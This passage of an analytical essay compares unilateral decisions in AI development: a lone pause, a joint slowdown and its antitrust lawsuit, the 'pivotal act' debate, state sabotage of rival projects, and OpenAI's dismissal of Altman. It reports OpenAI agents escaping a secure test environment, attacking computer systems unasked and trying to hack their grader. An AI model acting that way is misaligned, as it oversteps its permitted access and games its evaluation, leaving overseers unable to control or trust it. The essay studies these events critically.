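If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain how that comparison affected its decision, and its board and an independent trust must approve. This check is useful because every company can make the same excuse. Suppose five companies each add 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can say that stopping alone would lower the total only from 15% to 12%, but if all five continue for that reason, the total stays at 15%. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in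 absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

The case for a company stopping AI development on its own is that this imposes little on anyone, since nobody else has to do anything. Customers and investors may lose money, but hardly anyone has a right to a more powerful model next year. So a company needs much less justification to stop than to build. Its pause might also convince others that the danger is real, since bluffing this way would be expensive.

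One objection to pausing alone is that it would achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause and attracted tens of thousands of signatures. No laboratory paused because, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, none could be confident that the others would follow. He quotes Anthropic's view that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is probably right about a long pause but less convincing about a short one, because a company that stops to find a fault in its own systems benefits from finding it whatever its rivals do. In September 2026, according to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents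 had again escaped a secure test environment.

The company could also vindicate such a pause by finding the fault and publishing it for others to check. A long pause meant to set an example would succeed if rivals also paused. If they did not, and one of them caused a disaster, the company would have been right about the danger but would not have prevented the disaster.

### Stopping together

Because companies fear stopping alone, several have proposed acting together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, though not for a halt to training. He did so partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program grading them. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress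 while governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support within hours.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some conversations between companies would need an exemption from antitrust law. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

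In the United States, a company that pauses alone does not break the antitrust law against collusion, because the offence requires an agreement. Felstead had warned in June that a court might treat a joint pause as competitors agreeing to limit output, which courts usually condemn without considering the reasons. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. Verification and penalties would make a joint pause more likely to hold, but would also help to prove that an agreement existed. So the companies can lawfully pause alone, which they think is useless, but risk heavy damages if they agree to a joint pause that might work.

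Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, writes that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs seem optimistic about individual restraint, given how competition has affected it so far, but they are right that an agreement among four companies is still unilateral towards everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

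A law would address both complaints. Felstead says that if a statute required developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The official's order would have the same legal advantage over a private pact, although it would bind only companies in her own country. That limit matters to Amodei. In November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support one only if it included a verifiable freeze in China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone.

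### One act to end the race

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that even if one group made a powerful AI system that did what the group wanted, others would have equally powerful systems within months or a few years, and one of those could kill everyone. He concluded that the first group must carry out a "pivotal act", using its system to prevent the others from being built. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He said he did not advocate this and meant it only to indicate how powerful the act would have to be. He also argued that nobody had found an act weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

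In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, replied that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. He argued that a company that intends to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives other developers reason to fear it, and they may hurry, hide their work or try to stop the company first. Keeping the plan secret would not help much, because employees would know about it and others would guess. People who dislike imposing their will on the world would also leave the company or never join, so those who remained would be less likely to notice if the plan was bad.

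These harms arise whether or not the company ever gets the chance to act. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has a 10% chance of being first, and that acting would then lower the chance of a catastrophe by 40 percentage points. On average, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 × 40 = 4 points. If rivals hurry because they know about the plan, and this raises the chance by 5 points whether or not the company is first, the plan raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 point overall, even though the act itself would have been good.

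Critch also argued that even if something has to change the world's course, it does not follow that one group has to do it alone. Many people could bring about the same result through what he called a pivotal process, for example by demonstrating the danger publicly and persuading governments to control the hardware. They could correct one another's mistakes, and more of the people affected would have a say.

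Defenders of the pivotal act answered that this relies on governments that had just handled a pandemic badly and had not even banned the riskiest virus research afterwards. They also said the term was useful for stopping people from mistaking modest safety improvements for a solution. That warning is reasonable, but it also applies to the lone act. A group that doubts governments can manage a treaty needs some reason to think it can manage the whole world's computing with a new and barely tested AI system. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty backed by predictable law, which is much closer to Critch's process than to a single group's act.

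It is hard to imagine how anyone could confirm that a pivotal act had succeeded, because the rival systems it was meant to stop would never be built or tested. A group able to shut down every competitor would also have great influence over which evidence survived and who could publish it, so public approval of the group would be very weak evidence that the act was justified.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

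Governments already have some of the power that a pivotal act would need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes how states might use it. The paper argues that if one state seemed about to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They would therefore rather disable the project than let it finish, covertly at first and by open attack if that failed. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

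They present this partly as a description of what states would do anyway. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, keeping any conflict limited and letting each other inspect projects. The approach is attractive because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Unlike the builders' approach, it also gives every major power a kind of veto over a step that would endanger them all.

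Much of the criticism concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project first, based on an estimate of how far that secret project has advanced. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the line for triggering sabotage would be too unclear, and crossing it too hard to detect. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, also questioned the analogy in 2025 and worried about escalation between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines, and that states could agree on one, such as the full automation of AI research.

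A rough calculation shows why detection matters so much. Suppose that 5% of suspicious projects really are close to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies correctly raise the alarm about 80% of those, and wrongly raise it about 10% of the rest. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.040 / 0.135 = 30%.

Seven in ten attacks would hit a project that was not close to its goal. Better inspection would improve these odds, but a state that accepts thorough inspection could probably also accept a negotiated limit, which would make an attack unnecessary.

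The nearest precedent for sabotaging another state's AI project is Israel's raid on Osirak, which set off a secret weapons programme. A state whose AI project had been sabotaged might likewise hide the next one better and spend less time on safety. The attacker would have little chance of proving afterwards that it had been right, because the country it attacked would hold the evidence. Review by other states, which Buchanan and Keohane proposed for preventive force, would be more useful before an attack than after it, but covert sabotage prevents both.

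### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A non-profit board then controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they did so without consulting the staff, and they told Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, only moments before they told the public.

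Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. They were loyal to Altman, but they also had a financial interest, because a planned share sale would have made many of them rich. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part. Altman returned, and three of those four directors left the board.

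The directors stayed silent about their reasons, and many people assumed that they had panicked about some dangerous discovery. In March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the events found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Later accounts made the board's decision look much less like a sudden panic. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected him to undermine it. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk that he had written a 52-page memo for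 the directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. But he also said that much of his evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned, and that the board had been inexperienced and had rushed.

So the testimony strengthens the case for the directors' reasons but weakens the case for their procedure. Both judgements rest on what the directors knew and could have done at the time. With a few more weeks, they could have checked the memo, prepared a public explanation and found a successor whom the staff would accept. Further evidence can settle whether Altman misled them, because that depends on facts that already existed when they dismissed him. Even if he did, the dismissal failed to achieve its purpose, because it weakened oversight of OpenAI by leaving him more secure in his position and the board with fewer critics.

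### The five decisions compared

The table covers a company stopping alone, not the joint slowdown, which would need its own agreement.

| Decision | Could anyone reverse it? | Who agreed to it? | What were the alternatives? | Could anyone recognise success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI to make it safer | Less and less, as rivals respond and methods spread | Staff and investors, but not the people at risk | Safety research without joining the race, or setting an example from behind | Better industry practices, yes; a lower chance of catastrophe, hardly |
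| Stopping alone | Yes, though the lead may be gone | The company's leaders; others remain free to continue | A verified joint slowdown, or a law | Yes, if rivals follow or the company finds a fault and publishes it |
| A pivotal act | Probably not | Nobody outside the group | A treaty, or public demonstrations of the danger | Almost never, and the group might control the evidence |
| Sabotage by a state | The damage, but not the mistrust | Not the target country or its people | Inspection and negotiated limits | Rarely, because the target holds the evidence |
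| Dismissing Altman | Yes, within five days | Four directors, but not staff or investors | More checking, a public explanation, a prepared successor | Whether he misled the board, yes; the effect on AI risk, no |
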